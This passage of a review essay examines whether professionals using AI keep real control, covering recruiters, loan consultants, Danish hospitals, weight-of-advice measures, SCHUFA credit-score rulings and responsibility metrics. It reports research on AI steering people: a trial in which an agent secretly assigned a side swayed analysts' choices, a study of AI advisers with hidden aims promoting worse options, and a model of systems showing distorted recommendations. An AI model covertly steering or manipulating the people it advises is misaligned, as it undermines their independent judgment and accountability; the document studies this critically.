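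Delegating minor tasks can also give people more control. Several of the research interviewers said that when the AI summarised answers or suggested wording, they could pay more attention to the interviewee and the direction of the conversation. Liu and colleagues call this the "agency paradox", because people gained strategic control by giving up control over smaller tasks. The evidence for this gain is what participants said afterwards, since the high ratings show only that they felt in control while using AI.

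Other participants didn't consider these tasks minor. One refused to leave note-taking to the AI and still tried to memorise everything. Another said that taking away her cognitive load took away her control. A third still felt in control but "a bit more scattered", because she had more things to manage.

### Pressure to use AI

Recruiters who felt in charge of each hire often had less say over whether to use AI at all. One said the company had set every department a goal of using AI to be more productive in the next year. Another said the company was asking them to use it. A director thought any company that didn't use AI was "gonna die". Some people also saw colleagues closing cases faster.

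Applicants added to the pressure. Recruiters said that AI made it easier for people to apply for unsuitable jobs, so recruiters received more applications and relied more on automated filters. They also became suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too well. One treated words in bold as a "yellow flag" for AI use. Several relied on instinct and on their sense of whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, partly because they thought AI couldn't judge cultural fit. This made the decision feel like their own again, but Surati and colleagues warn that it may also bring back biases that recruiters hoped AI would reduce, and one recruiter said the same of her own judgements.

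Recruiters who are told to use AI don't necessarily lose impact control. A recruiter who has to use it for interview summaries may still decide how much weight to give each summary. Some recruiters set their own limits, such as not using AI for screening or keeping it out of interviews. But if an employer mainly rewards speed, time spent checking the output goes unrewarded. The recruiter can still give a summary less weight but has little opportunity to find out when they should.

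Feng and colleagues conclude that company policies also determine how software engineers and AI share the work before personal preference matters. Sixteen of the 20 engineers said their employers encouraged AI use, and some had to use particular tools regularly. Others worked at companies that banned agents or allowed only approved products. Several engineers described the pressure from management to use AI as a subtle loss of agency.

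At the other Danish hospital, the rules specified what to do with each AI output. The AI analysed knee X-rays for osteoarthritis within 25 seconds, and radiographers, who are trained to take images but not to diagnose, told patients the result. On the first day, an experienced colleague called Beta disagreed with the AI's diagnosis, and a senior radiologist agreed with Beta. Beta broke protocol and sent the patient for a further scan.

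Beta therefore had outcome control and used it. In later interviews, however, Beta regretted stopping the procedure, because doing so endangered a project meant to save resources, and wished they had waited to see how the AI did next time. Beta could change one patient's outcome, but the protocol still determined how much the AI's reading counted for all other patients.

### Loan consultants who could not override

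Professionals largely stop saying they are in control when they can no longer make the final decision. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 39 loan consultants at a large bank in 2019, as well as 14 managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its AI system. The system began as decision support that consultants could ignore. From 2017, a new version decided on loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. The AI had changed from an assistant to an arbiter, to use the labels from Lee, Lee and Mutlu's workplace interviews. Consultants entered the customer's details and passed on the AI's decision, but couldn't change it.

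Consultants who used to approve loans themselves did not say they were still in control. One felt "more like a data entry assistant". Like people in other occupations who do feel in control, they still supplied the system's inputs and had to face the customer. This suggests that feeling in control depends more on making the final decision than on being answerable for it or supplying the inputs. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies involved different jobs, countries and years.

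Some experienced consultants regained a little control over outcomes without permission. The system rejected people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it didn't verify how long they had lived there. One consultant said that changing the length of residence from one year to two might turn a refusal into an approval. The supplier could detect these changes. It usually ignored them when a single consultant was involved but intervened when it found a cluster in one branch.

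Consultants with little or no lending experience, some of whom had moved from the bank's front desk, by contrast felt that the system had empowered them, although they had no more control over the loans. One liked that refusals were final because this avoided long discussions with customers. Another said that "you can't actually make mistakes" when the system makes the decision. They felt competent as consultants, which is different from feeling in control of the loan. Those from the front desk had also gained a more prestigious job with the AI's arrival, so their satisfaction may owe as much to the new role as to the system.

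### Skills lost and gained

The right to override an AI is only useful to people who can tell when it's wrong, so reports of deskilling are also relevant to control. Some recruiters described losing skills or never developing them. One used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand and said that she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would have learned much more from proper training. The recruiter with one year's experience worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and when asked what she shouldn't use it for, she couldn't think of anything.

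Others had learned from AI. A recruiter who used ChatGPT to write Excel formulas had it explain why they failed, and could now write one kind of lookup formula herself. The recruiter who compared her work to reading from a prompter also said AI's plain explanations of technical jobs helped her talk to candidates.

Surati and colleagues also planned to ask participants whether they had lost any skills "as a result of relying on AI", and whether they could cope if the AI stopped working tomorrow. They didn't test anyone's skills. The wording was meant to make it easier to admit a loss, but it may also have encouraged people to report one.

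The junior software engineers rated their confidence in coding without AI before and after the debugging task. The average fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5, and six of the ten lowered their rating. Only five fixed all three bugs, so the task may simply have reminded them how much they didn't know, and the drop doesn't show that half an hour with an agent made them worse programmers. Their comments about everyday work are more informative. One realised during an outage how much they relied on AI. Another disliked putting their name to code when "I have no idea why it works". A third avoided agents for some tasks because finishing one task sooner might not help them do the next one faster.

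Senior developers had learned to program before these tools existed and drew on that experience when judging AI's code. One complained that juniors now reported problems without suggesting a cause. The experienced loan consultants saw their new colleagues similarly, and one said they would be "helpless" if something fell outside the system's set path. Both groups have an interest in presenting their own training as irreplaceable, and neither study tested juniors and seniors on the same task.

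In the Danish hospitals, AI helped some staff build skills but left others with fewer chances to practise. A radiographer called Alfa began comparing the AI's explanations with the knee X-rays and enjoyed learning to see what was wrong, although this wasn't part of the job and took extra time. In breast screening, the head of department found that junior radiologists were losing essential training because the AI handled most cases. The department then limited the AI to low-risk scans so trainees could learn from the more complex ones.

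## What does it mean to treat an AI output as advice?

Many of the recruiters and interviewers who felt in control described AI as a source of suggestions, and themselves as the people who decided. Psychologists study this division of roles with the judge-advisor model, which Sniezek and Buckley applied to human advisers in 1995. The "judge" makes the decision, and the adviser offers information or a recommendation that the judge may use or ignore. The judge can be less senior than the adviser. For example, a junior doctor who asks a professor about a dose is still the judge if the junior doctor alone decides what to prescribe. If an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, treating that output as advice means treating the system as the adviser and deciding for oneself whether to follow the recommendation.

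### Weight of advice

In a typical experiment, participants make an estimate, see the advice and then give a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first thinks of 40 mg, the system recommends 60 mg and the doctor prescribes 55 mg. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. Values outside this range are possible, since prescribing 65 mg would give 1.25. If the doctor had first thought of 60 mg, the formula would divide by zero, so it can't measure the effect of advice that confirms what someone already thinks.

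People often give advice too little weight. *How Managers Make Sense of AI Versus Human Advice*, a master's thesis (Kohl, 2026), reviews research on "egocentric discounting", the tendency to favour one's own opinion even when the adviser is at least as expert.

Different habits can produce the same average weight. Suppose two doctors each handle ten cases in which they first think of 40 mg and the system recommends 60 mg. One prescribes 50 mg every time. The other prescribes 60 mg in five cases and 40 mg in the other five. Both have an average weight of 0.5, but the first always combines the two opinions, while the second defers entirely to the system in half the cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the individual cases.

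The formula also needs a first estimate, which many professionals never make. A doctor who opens the order form with 30 mg already on the screen has no earlier figure to compare it with. Researchers can ask the doctor for an estimate first, but committing to one may change how the doctor treats the recommendation.

Even a first estimate made without the AI may reflect earlier advice. A doctor who has seen the system's recommendations for a year may start to think of similar doses unprompted. The weight of advice could then be low because the system has already changed the doctor's judgement. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

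They propose measuring several effects separately. In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients do well when their doctors have never used a tool, 78 when the doctors are using it for the first time, and 74 when they have used it all along. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 patients, which is the only effect a single session can show. The habituation effect is a loss of 4, so the overall effect is a gain of 4. If only 66 patients do well when experienced users lose the tool, there is also a "skilling effect" of −4, because these doctors now do worse than those who never had it.

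### When is an output only advice?

The judge-advisor model assumes that the judge is free to decide. At work, a professional is free to decide only if they have grounds for a decision other than the AI output, can depart from that output without any special burden or penalty, and have time to do so.

Other grounds for a decision might be an examination of the patient, an interview with the applicant or knowledge of the field. The recruiter who used ChatGPT to write questions about technologies she didn't understand could reject any of them, but had little basis for choosing which. Professionals also need time to consult these grounds. A doctor with two minutes per order may never open the patient's full history, even when it is one click away.

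Departing from an AI recommendation can take extra work when the recommendation is the default. Suppose a hospital's system fills in a dose of 30 mg, and any doctor who wants a different dose must write a justification for a senior colleague to read. The doctor knows the patient and is allowed to prescribe 50 mg. But if each justification takes ten minutes, a doctor who disagrees with six recommendations a day spends an hour on justifications. A sensible doctor might accept 30 mg when 35 mg seems slightly better, and write justifications only for larger differences.

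This recommendation is more than advice, because the doctor sometimes follows it to avoid the work of disagreeing. The weight of advice would not show this. A doctor who moves from 35 mg to the recommended 30 mg has a weight of 1 whether the system was persuasive or the form for disagreeing was too long. The recruiting director who had to defend any choice other than the system's was in a similar position. Lee, Lee and Mutlu describe AI in that role as a manager.

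A hospital may have good reasons to demand justifications, and doctors had to explain unusual prescriptions long before AI. But if doctors must give a written reason only when they depart from the system's recommendation, the hospital has given that recommendation some authority of its own. A rule that requires a written reason for every dose above 40 mg, whatever the system recommends, puts no extra burden on doctors who disagree with the system.

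### How managers describe AI advice

Kohl interviewed 11 managers online in February 2026. All of them said AI helped them prepare, for example by summarising information, generating options or challenging their assumptions. One used it "on the way to a solution", and another said that "in the end, I decide".

The managers said they checked AI outputs against their own knowledge, other sources or colleagues' opinions, and rejected outputs that conflicted with their judgement. They relied on AI more for routine analysis than for strategy or decisions about people. A single error could make them more cautious. By their own account, they had grounds for their decisions besides the AI's advice and were free to depart from it.

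One manager trusted AI more when its suggestions matched their own way of thinking. Such advice may make someone more confident without changing their decision much. The source of the advice may also matter, as Kohl cites research by Rizzo and colleagues in which managers preferred human advice even when the AI's information was as good or better.

Some of these managers had the opposite problem from the recruiting director, in that they found following AI hard to justify. They had to defend their decisions to superiors, colleagues and clients, and doubted that "the AI recommended it" would convince anyone when the stakes were high. One would avoid saying that a decision was based on AI advice and instead present it as the result of human analysis and experience.

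Not mentioning the AI also makes it harder for colleagues to tell how much it mattered. Kohl's interviews, like those with recruiters, can't show how much it mattered. The managers came from Kohl's professional network and online platforms, so they may have been unusually willing to reflect on their use of AI.

### Steering a decision through recommendations

The designer of an AI system can sometimes control a decision even though the person making it is free to reject every recommendation. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, use a mathematical model to work out when this is possible. They study cases where the designer and the decision-maker want different things, such as a bank that wants to maximise profit and a loan manager who is too cautious.

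In the model, each case has a target decision, which is the one the designer wants. The system makes a recommendation n, and the person's decision is

y = g(n, x)

where x is what the person notices about the case and g describes how they respond. The target, the recommendation and the decision all lie between 0 and 1. A designer who knows g doesn't have to show the system's honest estimate, and can show whichever number leads the person to the target.

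Xu and Dean prove that this works exactly when the target lies in the range of the person's responses, meaning the decisions they would make after some recommendation. This follows from the definition, because a target is in the range exactly when some recommendation produces it.

Their loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment. This manager's response to a recommendation is

g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))

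The manager acts on the square root of the odds. Suppose the system estimates a 0.8 chance that an applicant will repay, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the system honestly shows 0.8, the manager acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, or a chance of about 0.67. To get a decision that fits 0.8, the system has to show odds of 16 to 1, or a chance of about 0.94. This manager's responses cover everything from 0 to 1, so the designer can get a decision that fits any estimate by choosing which figure to show.

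A system can steer people's decisions further when they give more weight to its advice. Suppose another manager starts from 0.5 and always moves halfway towards the recommendation, which is a constant weight of advice of 0.5. Recommendations from 0 to 1 then produce decisions from 0.25 to 0.75. The system can get a decision of 0.7 by recommending 0.9, but to get 0.8 it would have to recommend 1.1, which is impossible. If the manager's weight of advice were only 0.2, the decisions would all lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

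Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, the system can learn the person's responses from past decisions, so the designer doesn't need to know them in advance. This holds even if all the system's recommendations during that period were honest. It helps if the records include applicants who looked the same to the manager but received different recommendations, because comparing the manager's decisions about them shows the effect of the recommendation.

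Steering can correct a bias. In another example, a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial is more lenient towards women. To get the same decision of 0.4 for a man and a woman, the system recommends 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her. Both recommendations are false, and if they stay in the file, a later reader without the judge's bias will see a large difference between two people whom the system rated the same.

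A judge may also realize that the system understates women's scores, work out the true scores, and go back to being lenient. If the designer responds by distorting the scores further, and the judge adjusts again, the scores carry less and less information. Xu and Dean also study the case where the designer and the judge anticipate each other, and the system gives only a range that contains the true score. The closer their aims, the more precise the recommendations can be. When their aims are extremely different, the system gives the same recommendation for everybody.

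This limit is theoretical, since Xu and Dean did not test it on real professionals. They assume that the system has perfect information about the target decision, that people respond without random variation, and that the person deciding has no information the system lacks. A doctor who examines a patient often has such information, which makes the doctor's response harder to predict. A professional's other grounds for a decision therefore do more to keep an output mere advice when they come from outside the system. Checking a loan score against a summary produced by the same system helps a loan manager much less.

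Xu and Dean warn that secret steering could allow "accountability laundering". The designer would get the result they wanted without answering to anyone, since the loan manager would sign the decision and be held responsible for it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Courts applying European data protection law have had to decide when a score stops being advice. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sends it to banks. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency described its methods in general terms, kept the weighting of the factors secret, and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

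Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

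The CJEU treated the score as a decision mainly because the alternative would leave a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the bank made a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score under those rules, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Treating the score as the decision makes the agency responsible under the rules, which prohibit such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

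Under this ruling, a score does not count as mere advice just because a bank calls it advice. The CJEU left national courts to decide, case by case, whether a bank draws strongly on SCHUFA's scores. German courts disagreed with one another, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In 2025 a court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific proof, partly because lending rules require banks to consider income and other factors.

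The court in Wiesbaden returned to OQ's case in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had applied for a €5,000 loan and received a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk" although SCHUFA held no record of missed payments. The lender argued that the score was one factor among many, but the court considered the lender's reliance on it sufficient for Article 22. The lender requested a score for every application, and SCHUFA had a special model for that type of loan.

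On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive (case I ZR 227/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that an applicant now has to show that the agency sent a company a score and that an unfavourable decision followed closely in time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the agency has to rebut this. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls this the "lightning and thunder rule".

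The court also rejected the argument that had persuaded some of the higher regional courts. A bank's legal duty to make its own assessment of creditworthiness doesn't show how much weight the score has in practice. Similarly, a loan officer's right to override a score doesn't show how often the officer does so.

A rejected applicant can't show what the bank would have decided without the score, just as a researcher can't calculate the weight of advice without a first estimate. The court's presumption fills this gap by putting the burden of proof on SCHUFA. This is reasonable in a lawsuit, but it is not evidence of how bank employees decide. If a bank refused someone because of low income shortly after receiving a poor score, the presumption would still apply until SCHUFA rebutted it.

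The ruling was only a partial victory for applicants. The Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed anyone, and the Federal Court of Justice disagreed. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases were sent back to Dresden. A new German provision on scoring was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, so later cases may be decided under different rules.

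Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), likewise held in June 2026 that the possibility of a score influencing a decision isn't enough. A mail-order company had requested a man's credit score, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. But the lower court had not established that the company made any particular decision about him. Courts in both countries therefore require that the score influenced an actual decision, but the German court has made that influence easier to prove.

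Another Austrian dispute, which concerned professionals more directly, was over a system the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' prospects. Its advisers were to use the estimates when deciding on support. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) recorded the objection that only non-binding internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, so some decisions might rest on the estimate alone. In September 2025 a lower court found that the system complied with data protection law. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that advisers kept full authority over decisions, and AK Wien's *Transparenz und Informationsrechte* reports that they could depart from the estimate.

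In practice, whether the estimate is only advice also depends on how much time advisers have for each jobseeker and whether they must justify departing from the estimate.

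## Does the feeling of control match real influence?

Interviews show how much control professionals think they have. To test whether they are right, researchers can change the advice and see whether the decision changes too. In one such experiment, which did not involve AI, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. According to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, the listed prices swayed the agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

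In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested professional analysts in a similar way. Each analyst worked with an AI agent, and a coin flip determined which side the agent took on each question. The research came from Anthropic, which makes the agent. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions.

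### A coin flip for every decision

The 50 analysts all worked in causal inference, which means estimating the effects of something from data. They had to evaluate an advisory service run by Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and considered a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% good enough. But the board hadn't said how to measure productivity.

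The analysts had to make four decisions, including that one, before they could estimate the gain, and each had two defensible options. The table combines the options Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment* with results from the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who chose the agent's side |
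|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

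Neither option is simply correct. For example, if the service advises farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare may rise while yield per unit of cost falls. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

The analysts used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat its assigned option as its own view, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case that the data allowed. The agent was also told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against the assigned option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

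Across the four decisions, they chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%.

The analysts would have made some of those choices anyway, so the researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The average difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

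The two figures are consistent if no analyst chose an option just to contradict the agent. Out of 100 decisions, 72 would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. The other 28 would have stayed the same, and the agent would by chance have favoured the analyst's choice in about half of these, or 14. Adding 72 and 14 gives the 86 decisions that matched the option the agent favoured.

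In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point.

In 38 cases the analyst had already expressed a preference. Analysts changed their minds in 60% of these cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote code for the plan but argued for a different approach on two decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

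### From the four decisions to the recommendation

The agent also took a side on the final recommendation, but had less direct influence there. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's side had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

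The trial also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but the evidence for it was weaker still (p = 0.110). With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a real, moderate effect on the recommendation.

By this stage, however, the estimate largely determined the recommendation. An analyst whose earlier choices had produced an estimated gain of 7% would have struggled to tell the board to end the service, whichever side the agent took. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers predicted each recommendation to roll out or end the service from the sides the agent had taken on the four earlier decisions. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

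The agent could therefore influence the recommendation without discussing it. Recruiters who let AI write the interview questions and scoring rubric may be in a similar position when they choose between finalists. The 82% figure is less certain than the result for the four decisions because it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned and from at most 50 recommendations.

### The analysts' own accounts

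In a survey after the task, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could no longer see their conversation with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

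The 15%, the most quoted of these figures, is weak evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. In the survey, they gave their reasons but were not asked where those reasons came from. Someone who picks a statistical method for a reason they learned from a colleague can explain the choice honestly without mentioning the colleague.

Although 52% of the analysts considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's, almost half did not, so many saw the agent's contribution as substantial. The question was also about the final recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence. Analysts might have answered differently about the choice of productivity measure.

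The analysts rated their confidence from 0, about as good as a coin toss, to 100, meaning they would stake their professional reputation on the conclusion. Those who had taken the agent's side on all four decisions averaged 71, close to the others' average of 73. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side. If they had realised how easily it could have led them to the opposite choices, those who always followed it should have been less sure.

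Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same caution applies to the recruiters who said they alone decided.

### Would other professionals do the same?

The agent had instructions to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent might be less insistent. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

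The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, whereas an agricultural economist might already have had firm views about productivity. Almost a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. With a group of 50, though, the trial could have detected only a large difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

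Another study suggests that expertise may help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those with more expertise were more likely to break the task into parts and examine what the agent produced, though they finished less of the task. The study did not randomise the agent's opinions, so it does not show how much the agent influenced the professionals.

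Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason to be cautious about smaller effects.

### Calculating the human share

Employers can rarely flip a coin to decide what their software recommends. Douer and Meyer developed a measure that doesn't require this, the responsibility quantification model. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, it measures how much uncertainty about an outcome remains once someone knows the system's output:

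Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the system's output. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability p of "yes", it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This value is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The 2018 paper applies the formula to a weapon system in which automation classifies an object and a person decides whether to attack. "Responsibility" here means the person's causal share in the outcome, not blame.

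Suppose a loan officer approves half of all applications, so H(Z) is 1. The software recommends approval for half of them too. If the software is weak, the officer might follow it in 60% of cases, whether it recommends approval or refusal. Knowing its recommendation then hardly helps anyone guess the officer's decision:

H(Z|Y) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97

Dividing by 1 gives the officer a score of 0.97. With much better software, the officer might follow it in 95% of cases and would then score 0.29. An officer who always followed the software would score 0.

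The model can also predict the score from how accurate the person and the system are. It assumes that the person acts rationally, knows how good the system is, and has information whose errors are unrelated to the system's. For example, a loan officer might be right 69% of the time alone and use software that is right 93% of the time. If half of all applicants would repay and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should overrule the software only about once in 500 cases, despite being free to do so every time. The score would be about 0.02.

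Two laboratory experiments compared such scores with how responsible people felt. Participants classified items with help from systems of different quality. The model's predictions of each person's responsibility correlated strongly with both the responsibility calculated from what the person did and how responsible the person reported feeling. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

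In that setting, people's feelings followed their real influence quite well. The strong correlation doesn't show that they judged the amount correctly, since it would also appear if they all overestimated their share by the same amount. The task may also have made the system's influence easier to notice, because participants who had a category in mind could see when the system chose a different one. In the trial with analysts, the agent's opinions came mixed with code, results and explanations, and often arrived before the analyst had an opinion to compare them with.

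The score measures what an officer added beyond the software's output, regardless of how carefully they thought. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1, because nobody could predict the decisions from the software's output. An officer who studied every file and independently reached the software's conclusions would score 0.

The analysts' apparent influence depends heavily on how it is measured. If their choices split evenly between the two options, siding with the agent 86% of the time gives a score of 0.58 under the formula. This might suggest that the analysts contributed more than half, although the coin flip determined about 72% of their choices. Entropy rises steeply when a person departs from the system's advice even occasionally, so someone who often defers can still score fairly high.

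The basic formula also covers only one decision at a time, but the analysts' recommendation depended on four earlier choices. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* extends the approach to decisions in which conditions change over time.

### Were the analysts persuaded?

One view of the trial is that the analysts' sense of ownership was an illusion. In most cases they would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way, and would presumably have defended it just as confidently, so their stated reasons can't explain why they picked one option over the other. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling the result classic subconscious manipulation.

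That description goes too far. The agent gave its reasons openly and honestly, and the analysts could check them against the data. People often accept good arguments without giving up their agency. Suppose a colleague points out that yield per hectare doesn't account for the cost of extra fertiliser, and an analyst therefore switches to yield per unit of cost. The analyst has understood a reason and acted on it. The reason would be just as good even if a coin flip had decided which side the colleague argued, as happens in debating competitions.

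Working with the agent may also have been sensible. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI. Those 11 had chosen not to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the analysts.

The analysts mostly heard one side, which is a problem for this defence. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone who accepts a good argument for yield per hectare without considering the case for yield per unit of cost has judged an argument but hasn't compared the options. The analysts were qualified and free to make that comparison themselves.

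Other research suggests that people also accept bad arguments. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people who made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some consulted an AI adviser with a hidden aim of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. This made the odds of preferring a worse option about five to eight times as high. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, still called these advisers helpful. The participants were not professionals deciding within their own field, so the result may not apply to analysts.

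The amount of information may matter as well as its quality. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An analyst who receives six reasons in ten seconds may have more to think about, but may also give up checking them.

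The analysts' claim to own their conclusions is fair if it means that they agreed to them and can defend them, but mostly wrong if it means that they would have reached them without the agent's opinion. In Toida's terms, they could truthfully say "I decided" and "I could have chosen something else", but not "I was not guided". A board that hires an analyst for an independent opinion is paying for a judgment that was not guided.

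### Telling persuasion from going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". The repeated arguments don't settle this, because an analyst who went along might repeat them just as a persuaded one would, needing a justification for the survey and having no other.

A new trial could vary the agent's arguments as well as the side the agent takes. Some analysts would get strong reasons, some weak ones and some only a recommendation. If analysts follow the agent because its reasons convince them, they should follow it much less when the reasons are weak. If they follow it just as often, the reasons have little effect on their decisions.

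The agent could also write the code for both options before saying which it prefers. In an ordinary session, disagreeing may mean asking the agent to redo its work, so some analysts may agree just to finish. If far fewer analysts agreed with the agent once both versions were ready, the effort of disagreeing would explain part of the 86%.

To test whether the agent's argument had a lasting effect, the same analysts could work without the agent a few weeks later to evaluate a different programme that raised the same question about productivity. Those whom the agent had persuaded should tend to use the measure it had argued for and be able to say when the other would be better, while those who had gone along with it without being persuaded should return to their usual habits. Forgetting would make the results harder to interpret, since someone persuaded by an argument may not remember it a month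 later.

Researchers could also ask analysts to think aloud while they decide, as the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study did. This can show whether someone weighs the agent's reasons or says "fine" and moves on. But having to speak may make people more careful than usual. In the card-forcing experiment described earlier, merely reminding people that they were making a decision weakened the magician's influence.

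Even if all these tests showed that the analysts had been persuaded, their opinions would not be independent. In the trial, coin flips determined which way each analyst was steered, but an ordinary agent usually favours the same options. Ten analysts who used it could all weigh its arguments properly and still make the same four choices. A board might then take their matching reports as ten separate confirmations. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

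## When does following AI become automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system despite other available evidence, either by following its suggestion or by failing to act because it made none. Researchers can count the resulting errors only when they know the right answer. The analysts took the agent's side in 86% of their decisions, but each question had two defensible answers, so this doesn't show automation bias.

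### Two kinds of error

People make a commission error when they act on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error when they overlook something because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a patient's file records an allergy to penicillin. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because the AI recommends it makes a commission error. If the system instead checks the doctor's prescriptions for allergies, a doctor who prescribes penicillin because no warning appeared makes an omission error. In both cases, the doctor didn't use evidence that was in the file.

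The Danish radiologist Theta risked making omission errors, because concentrating on the AI's markings could make it easier to miss a tumour the AI hadn't marked.

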